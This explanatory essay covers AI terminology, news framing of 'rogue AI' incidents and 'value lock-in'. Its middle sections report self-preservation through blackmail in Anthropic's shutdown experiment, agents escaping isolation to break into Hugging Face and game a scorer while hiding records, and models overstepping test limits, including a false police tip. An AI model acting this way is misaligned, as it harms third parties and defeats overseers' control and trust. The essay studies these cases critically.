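Researchers have tried to clear up the confusion by adding qualifiers, as in Christiano's "intent alignment". In 2023 OpenAI named a team "superalignment" for its work on systems much smarter than people, the kind of work MIRI had originally meant by "aligning". Jha and colleagues recommend further qualified terms. These terms help specialists who already know about the confusion, but there is little sign that customers or legislators have adopted them.

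### The widening of "safety"

"Safety" has had a similar history. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the companion to the essay on alignment, quotes a researcher who recently said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Its author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In this account, people worried about human extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 because it also covered respectable problems such as self-driving car crashes. The broader meaning caught on so well that some of them later needed a new term, "existential safety", for their original subject.

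Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, instead measure the change against safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. Safety science usually defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as acceptable depends on the industry and the use. Harm to health traditionally means death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma.

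Fearnley and Habli found that "safety" has widened from this baseline through concept creep, which Haslam described in psychology as the spread of terms for harm. The word has spread sideways to systemic injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates, and to the risk that AI destroys humanity, and downward to milder harms, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli discussed selected papers and official documents rather than counting uses over time, so their work shows that the wide meanings exist but not how common they are.

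The risk of extinction is a later addition from the point of view of an engineer who certifies braking systems, but the people who adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 treated it as the main subject and saw self-driving cars as the addition. It is also hard to see extinction as a different kind of harm from death. Fearnley and Habli make a stronger argument when they point out that existential risk also includes people losing control over their own future, which safety engineers did not traditionally assess.

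Their section on mild harms shows how easily careful authors can drop a condition. It cites Qiu and colleagues for the finding that the mental state of more than 34.4% of "participants" got worse after they talked with character-based chatbots. But Qiu and colleagues had reported a share of simulations, in which software played vulnerable users.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the wider meaning is good or bad overall. It encourages developers to look for harms that an engineer might miss and to specify which ones they have dealt with, but it also overloads the people responsible. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. After the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its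 declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

### Two governments drop the word

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to Fearnley and Habli, its early concerns included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and AI's influence on democracy. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

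On June 3, 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The center would still test AI systems for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

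*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* blames the Trump administration and technology companies for treating AI safety as a form of "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and human extinction. This is one researcher's opinion, and neither government gave that as its reason, but it fits what each of them announced. By 2025 "safety" covered both engineered viruses and biased hiring software, so a politician who disliked work on bias had a reason to avoid the term altogether. The essay acknowledges that early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias, which made the association easier.

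Officials said openly what they wanted the institutes to do, so neither renaming hid a change of purpose. The British name may still mislead someone who knows only the name, because "security" usually means protection against an attacker, and a system can escape its operators' control without one. The institute still works on that problem, and it runs the Alignment Project, a £15 million research grant program that Smart and colleagues mention. The British government thus dropped "safety" and kept "alignment", although the two words once referred to much the same research.

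### Government rules on a model's values

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate facts and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its chief example of an ideology to keep out, and cites an image generator that had changed the race or sex of America's founders. It covers only government purchases, so a company may sell other models to the public.

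Chinese rules cover many more products. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical tests for these requirements. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

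Neither government used the word "alignment" for these requirements. Trump's order came closest, describing diversity, equity and inclusion as an "existential threat" to reliable AI, a phrase that AI researchers normally reserve for dangers to humanity. Researchers, however, have used "alignment" in this context. Smart and colleagues found a paper on value alignment for which researchers had trained a model on Chinese laws and texts about morality.

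Both governments took up the part of the idea that Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness, in that they judge a model's answers by a standard from outside the company. Chinese officials openly name the values that a model must support. Trump's order requires neutrality, but he also made a judgment about values when he singled out one ideology as the main threat to neutrality. Companies also face different penalties, since an American developer risks losing a federal contract, while a Chinese one may be unable to offer its service to the public at all.

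Neither set of requirements addresses the problem that MIRI and Christiano had in mind, because a model could meet every one of them and still hide its goals. In Christiano's terms, a chatbot that refuses a political question because its developer told it to is aligned with the developer, whatever its user wanted. The usual training method works equally well for either government's requirements. In a 2018 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Jan Leike and colleagues called their approach to learning from feedback "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people supply enough feedback.

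## How evidence of misalignment is reported as "rogue AI"

Misaligned AI systems pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Since 2023 the public has heard several stories about such systems, including a fictional drone that killed its operator, chatbots that blackmailed executives in an experiment, and software that really did break into another company's computers. All three have become stories about "rogue AI". A rogue employee has motives of their own and often means harm, so calling an AI system "rogue" adds the claims that it has independent goals and that it is hostile, each of which needs its own evidence.

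### A drone simulation that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's online account, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to fire. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

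The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is reasonable as a thought experiment, and it resembles Wiener's warning about machines that win on points. If a drone's score rewards destroying targets and nothing rewards obedience, the operator is an obstacle. A simulation would also have been evidence that a real training process had produced this strategy. For that to happen, programmers would have had to build a simulated world with an operator the drone could kill and a tower it could bomb.

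This certainty shift, from what might happen to what had happened, began with the expert. Journalists who repeated the claim were quoting a senior officer, much as those who repeated the meteorite comparison were quoting a government report. The correction was quick and clear because it depended on a simple fact, whether the Air Force had run a simulation. Later cases have been harder to correct because something did happen, and people disagree about what it meant.

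### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called "agentic misalignment". An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, for example by reading and sending email. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies in fictional business settings. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a firm's email and has the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the emails that the firm is changing direction, that an executive named Kyle will shut the model down that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair.

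The researchers ran this scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to expose him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the setup. In an adapted version, o3 made the threat in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

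In the study's control condition, the firm kept its old goal and the replacement model shared it. Almost none of the models blackmailed anyone, even though the affair was still in the emails, so the behavior depended on the conflict over goals and not just on the opportunity.

But the researchers had also "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as they wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025). They expected models in real use to have better options, such as raising an objection. They knew of no case of such behaviour in real use, according to a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

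In that passage, Anthropic also used the study's strongest language, writing that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and that the behavior came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". A journalist who wrote that Claude had chosen to blackmail someone was therefore describing the behavior as Anthropic had.

### What happened to the 96%

Fortune's headline gave a blackmail rate of "up to 96%" for leading models whose goals or existence were under threat. This is a fair summary because it includes the threat and the words "up to". The Jerusalem Post later wrote that Claude Opus 4 had attempted "blackmail and other insider-style misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". But the 96% covered only blackmail and came from repeated runs of one scenario. The newspaper also placed the figure in tests before the model's release, although Anthropic published it a month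 after the release. The newspaper did mention that the company was simulated and that threats triggered the behavior.

Several conditions lie behind the number, and losing any of them leads to a different mistake:

| Condition behind the 96% | What a reader may conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The model faced both a shutdown and a conflict over its goal | Models blackmail people in ordinary use |
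| The researchers had closed off milder options | Models prefer blackmail to objecting |
| The 100 runs all used one scenario | Models misbehave in almost every situation |
| It was the highest rate among 16 models | All AI systems are about equally likely to do this |

International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* omitted more context from its headline about a different Anthropic study. The headline claimed that "AI Was Hiding Dangerous Intent 70% of the Time", while the article explains that this was one experimental model. Politicians have heard about such research without any percentage. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research told senators that researchers were already seeing models "scheming", or knowingly deceiving people while pursuing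 other goals. Liu's account does not specify whether this had happened in experiments or in real use.

News coverage has also dropped conditions from Anthropic's later reassurances about the experiment. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now claims to have completely removed the behavior from newer models. In a follow-up on its research blog, Anthropic more cautiously described "substantial progress" on the original tests.

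Even a rate of zero would be hard to interpret, because a model may recognize the test. In one version of the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of the test. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

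### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The company meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then examined about 1,300 of the agents' records. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

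The test helps explain this, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. Many agents given an impossible task looked for another way to get a passing score. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

The corrected motive is less like theft but arguably more worrying, because agents that learn to fool a scorer could defeat a method people use to check what models can do, whereas stealing an answer only cheats on one question. The break-in was also clearly misaligned by the definition above. The instructions limited agents to one approach, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds and unethical. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack anyway, though at least one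 refused because it judged the activity malicious.

"Rogue" is a poor description of this. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and Wijk and colleagues did not report any wish to harm Hugging Face or escape from human control. But some agents went beyond their assigned task, risking failure to gather information for the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to work together, which might explain this, but the investigators could not look into how the behavior arose.

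The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. After newspaper reports about the incident, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, demanded answers from OpenAI. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) says in its title that the agents "Went Rogue to Conduct Major Cyber Breach & Conceal Their Operations". The agents did conceal things, but mostly from the automatic scorer. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A reader of the title would probably think they were hiding from the people in charge.

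The finding that the agents "rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" is the best available, but it is provisional. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and mainly studied one week of activity, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after that. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze it. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and may have made the agents look less deceptive than they were.

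### A false murder tip and a "misconfiguration"

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some Claude models had also gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, saying it had left the test connected to the internet. By September the company had found four such incidents, and a search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious.

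Some accounts of these incidents leave out the misalignment entirely. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, treats them as a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026) gives a similar explanation: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

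Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the test's instructions described a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic called these problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The misconfiguration let Claude reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why Claude continued despite signs that they were real.

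On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, a Claude model that could not reach a tool it needed ran commands on a university's server. In another, a model obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term is fairly accurate but also flattering, since people usually praise persistence.

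In the case that made headlines, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had repeatedly detected it was in a test, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have seen someone matching a description, though the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought that Claude was "producing example content for the task, rather than trying to mislead anyone", but added that this view might change. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), published by the little-known website Bot Mutiny, gave the fullest account. Despite the site's sensational name, the article quoted Anthropic's report at length.

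Better-known outlets made more mistakes. The police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police* (2026) applied the word to "the rogue behavior" in its headline. TechRadar also wrote that Anthropic took two weeks to discover the tip, when it took ten, an error in the company's favor. An Agence France-Presse story, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), listed the White House among the organizations affected, but Anthropic had written in the report only that it had briefed the White House.

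Some harsh headlines were fair. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, described the model in his headline as "Posing as a Person Who Might Have Information". This is close to the police's complaint that the system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a murder. The complaint is justified whatever caused the behavior, because a detective who follows a false lead loses the same amount of time whether the sender meant to mislead or was filling in an example.

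Blaming all of these failures on bad prompts would be the opposite mistake. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also acknowledged that people give models vague tasks every day. A model that is safe only when its instructions list every forbidden action will cause trouble in ordinary use.

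### "Rogue AI" in the Senate

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a hearing on September 30, 2026, officially titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (2026), before a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The word "rogue" was already common in the press. *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026), a cartoonist's account of the hearing, links to an article on the conservative site the Daily Wire whose web address contains the words "ai bot goes rogue hacks rival". The address describes about 700 agents as one bot, and "rival" suggests a commercial motive that the investigators did not find. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, refers to AI's "rogue capabilities". This widens the word's meaning further, since a capability is rogue only when something uses it against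 instructions.

Experts also said things at the hearing that were easy to overstate. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months." That answer is easier to quote than the narrower explanation he then gave, which was that one OpenAI model had produced reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand.

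Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying of the agents that "they're a product", and that whoever makes a product recklessly should pay for the damage. He announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His argument does not depend on the agents having gone rogue, because a company can be reckless whatever its agents want. An accurate account of the break-in therefore supports the bill at least as well as the word "rogue" does.

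The word "rogue" could even help a company in court. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal laws usually require proof of a person's intent, which is hard to show when an autonomous system does the damage. A developer whose agents "went rogue" can say that nobody intended what they did. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for certain serious harms even if no one was at fault.

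Senators also drew different conclusions from the same framing. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst took part in a hearing about rogue AI and still argued that the United States must not fall behind China, while Democrats mostly asked for mandatory safety standards. As far as the reports show, these positions depended more on views about China and regulation than on what the agents had been trying to do.

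### The comparison with ape-language research

The strongest criticism of research on misaligned models appeared a year before these incidents, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared studies of "scheming", which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss the subject.

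In the best-known ape story, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some people took this as a new name for the animal, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to test whether apes could learn language, reviewed his recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

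Summerfield and colleagues wanted scheming research to avoid three faults they identified in the ape research: reading too many human traits into animals, relying too much on anecdote and description, and lacking a strong theory. The first applies fairly directly to the blackmail study. The terms "blackmail" and "deliberate strategic reasoning" describe a motive, but the researchers observed text containing a threat.

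Anthropic's researchers have a good answer to the second objection. They counted results over many runs and included a control in which the behavior almost disappeared, neither of which was possible with one chimpanzee and one swan. They can also argue that a threatening email does the same damage whether or not the model "wants" anything. A harder objection is that skilled researchers who design a scenario to produce blackmail will probably succeed, so the 96% rate partly measures their skill. It is evidence that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how often models do so outside such scenarios.

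The incidents of 2026 weaken that objection considerably. Nobody designed the test at OpenAI to produce a break-in, and the systems that agents broke into belonged to a real company. The evidence also now covers hundreds of agents and over a thousand records, so it is no longer a collection of anecdotes. The incidents do not strictly contradict Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no real cases, because that statement was about blackmail and similar acts in deployed models, and the incidents happened during testing and internal use. But they show that models sometimes take seriously harmful actions that no researcher arranged.

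The incidents do much less to address the worry about human traits. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. This could reflect something like excitement, or the model could be imitating what people write in such situations. The finding about motive also relies on what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, which nobody had for Washoe, but they still had to interpret it, often with another model's help. Nobody has a good theory, either. Impossible tasks, large budgets and a way to communicate explain a lot about July 2026 in hindsight, but nobody has shown that they predict when the next group of agents will do the same.

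### Do stories about rogue AI make models worse?

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes films about murderous computers, research on deception and news about rogue agents. In a statement quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic said the original source of the blackmail was text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This explanation is convenient for the company because it puts part of the responsibility on other people's writing, but it is also testable.

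*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea by training small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For the third, they added invented documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the text. For the fourth, they added a similar amount about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

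Each model then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of these questions and none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to new topics. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
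|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, raising the rate by six percentage points on matching questions and not at all on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the increase took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. Tice and colleagues call this a "notable increase" in their summary but describe it as modest in the body of the paper. The summaries in earlier cases had a similar slight shift in certainty.

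The effect also reversed after the usual further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model given extra bad examples then made fewer misaligned choices than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that unwanted behavior may be easier to train away if a model has seen more of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted.

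Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favorable text as well as stories about evil machines, so the improvement does not show that the stories caused the problem. The experiment also has limits. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than running a company's email, the models were far smaller than the ones people use, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

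The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents and persisted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Companies worried about what their models learn from the news can therefore add good examples to their training data, which is much more practical than relying on journalists to write less about AI systems that misbehave.

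## Value lock-in, one phrase with two origins

Researchers use "value lock-in" for two different worries. One is that a future civilization will fix a single set of values so firmly that those values last for millions of years. The other is that language models trained on old text will keep repeating attitudes that much of society has given up. Two groups seem to have arrived at almost the same phrase separately, and later writers merged the two worries. This differs from the history of "alignment", which researchers stretched from one problem to several.

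### A future that can no longer change

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be good or bad, but it has no rivals to force it to change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treated a permanently bad society as a catastrophe of the same order as human extinction. Such a society might be one that nobody wants but people can't coordinate to leave, one that a few people force on the rest, or one that most people want by mistake.

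William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to value lock-in. His historical example is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han emperors favored Confucianism, which then dominated for most of the next two thousand years.

This literature considers periods much longer than two thousand years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) asked whether anyone could hold values fixed for millions or even trillions of years. They define global value lock-in as the point before which powerful actors might adopt many different values, and after which they might adopt only a few of these. They apply the term to lock-in that lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

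Ord had defined lock-in by what people are able to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it by what a very well-informed observer could predict, because it is unclear whether an AI system designed to dislike a change is "able" to make it. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

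### How AI could make values permanent

Past regimes fell to invaders, lost their direction when a ruler died, or gave way to rebels and new technology. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, fell to invaders after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human can, so their argument does not depend on superintelligence.

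A regime first has to preserve its values exactly. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored AI mind, or a digital copy of a human one, could answer such questions. Computers can also protect stored data from decay by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong (an invented figure), the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about:

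3 × (1/1,000)<sup>2</sup> = 3 in a million

With five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to store them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

The regime then needs AI systems that act on these values and keep doing so. This requires solving the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would do. The systems only need to be about as capable as people, and they can be slow and expensive, because a regime without rivals can ban anything that would outcompete them. A system might still change its goals as it learns about the world. To prevent this, the regime could restart an unchanged copy for each important decision, give several copies the evidence in different orders, and let them vote. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, a sufficiently cautious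 regime could forbid it, and even halt all progress in philosophy or technology.

Finally, the regime has to survive. It could keep everything it needs in many places and run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. AI systems could do all the essential work, so strikes and mutinies would not threaten it. It could also assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, renting enough chips to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. To bring this down to a tenth of output, computing would have to become 70 times cheaper. That would take about 7 to 24 years at the historical rates the paper cites, which range from 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. The regime could probably manage with much less surveillance,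 as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space.

The argument assumes that AGI exists, that people can align it, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid but are less certain of the one about stable goals. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

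These are claims about what is possible, and the paper says much less about what is likely. It does point out that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, a society will almost certainly end up in one. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability over 50,000 years is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

The chance can change over time, but a society that made it permanently tiny would already have stabilized something important about itself. Not all stability would be bad, since a society might reasonably want to make basic rights permanent while leaving most other things open to a vote.

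Recent events support these doubts about stable goals. Voting among copies removes random errors, but not errors the copies share. Most of the agents in contact with one another joined the break-in at Hugging Face, so a majority vote among them would presumably have approved it. A regime would need much better systems than these before it could trust them to preserve its values for a century, let alone a million years.

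### Attitudes left over in old training data

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues warned of "value lock" in a critique of large language models. They meant that technology relying on such a model "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings" (quoted in *Composing New Urban Futures with AI*), or treats them as settled fact. A model learns from text written before a certain date. If public discussion then changes quickly, as it did with the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements, the model goes on producing the earlier language until its developers train it on newer text. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind took up the concern later that year in a survey of the harms of language models.

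The two ideas differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Long-term future | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A whole civilization | The people who use a model or whom it describes |
| Duration | Millions of years or more | Until developers retrain or replace the model |
| Cause | Powerful actors use AI to entrench their values, or values stabilize by default | Developers do not refresh the training data |
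| Remedy | Avoid irreversible decisions and keep ways to change course | Train on newer and more carefully chosen text |

Both ideas describe technology keeping values fixed when people might otherwise have changed them. Training on newer data would solve the problem Bender described, but it would not weaken a world government's hold on power.

### How the two phrases merged

The two phrases merge in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks. The title of its entry *Bias and discrimination (value lock and outcome homogenization)* has Bender's shorter form, "value lock", but the text below uses "value lock-ins" and explains the term in Bender's words about older, less inclusive understandings. That text probably comes from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a survey of options for governing generative AI.

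The catalogue lists this entry under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, one of 24 subdomains in the classification that MIT researchers set out in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Bender's concern belongs there, but someone who has read MacAskill and looks up "value lock-in" in the catalogue could conclude that the danger is biased chatbots. Drexler's warning about nanotechnology became hard to find in the same way.

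Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, brought the two ideas closer together. They define lock-in as the entrenchment of biased values and beliefs across a whole society. This is a larger problem than Bender's, but the definition sets no minimum duration. They cite Weidinger's survey for the term and call the risk from today's systems "pressing". The evidence they cite for this is indirect. In one experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated language model changed their views, but this does not show that a society's values have become harder to change.

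Their remedy is to train AI to follow moral progress. They trained models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for people of those times. They then tested whether an AI system could keep up with changing values, predict later ones and influence simulated people without holding back their moral progress. No method did best on every test, and extending the latest trend usually did worse than keeping up with current values. They call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

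The scoring also has a philosophical problem. In the tests of prediction and influence, a system scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. This treats later values as better, although the paper describes its approach as value-neutral. If a society became more cruel over time, a system that followed it would score well.

### Lock-in for a single user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller version of value lock-in, which it calls "reward lock-in". In its example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist who wants more, but he goes back to wanting none if the system stops showing them.

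Suppose developers train the system to satisfy the preferences Bob had when they first measured them. If he was his old self then, the system leaves him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies, it keeps showing them to him, although he would have lost interest without it. The system has locked in a temporary state of mind because developers happened to record that one.

Satisfying Bob's preferences as they change is no better. The first conspiracy theory costs the system 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but each later one earns 100 because he has changed. Over ten rounds the total is:

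−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

The system therefore does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. Their term is clearer than most because readers can see from the word "reward" that it refers to one system's goal, not the future of humanity.

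### When people and models learn from each other

Developers train language models on what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loop could entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it, tells the AI the result and receives the AI's combined estimate. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice.

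Whether this matters depends on trust. If *N* − 1 people each give the AI's view a weight of *b*, and the AI gives each of theirs a weight of *a*, their beliefs settle on a wrong answer when:

(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

The left side is the factor by which an opinion's strength changes each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, the opinion fades to about 35% of its original strength after ten round trips. If it is 1.1, the opinion grows to about 260% and eventually outweighs the new measurements. With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights exceed 0.1. According to the paper, people usually give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks.

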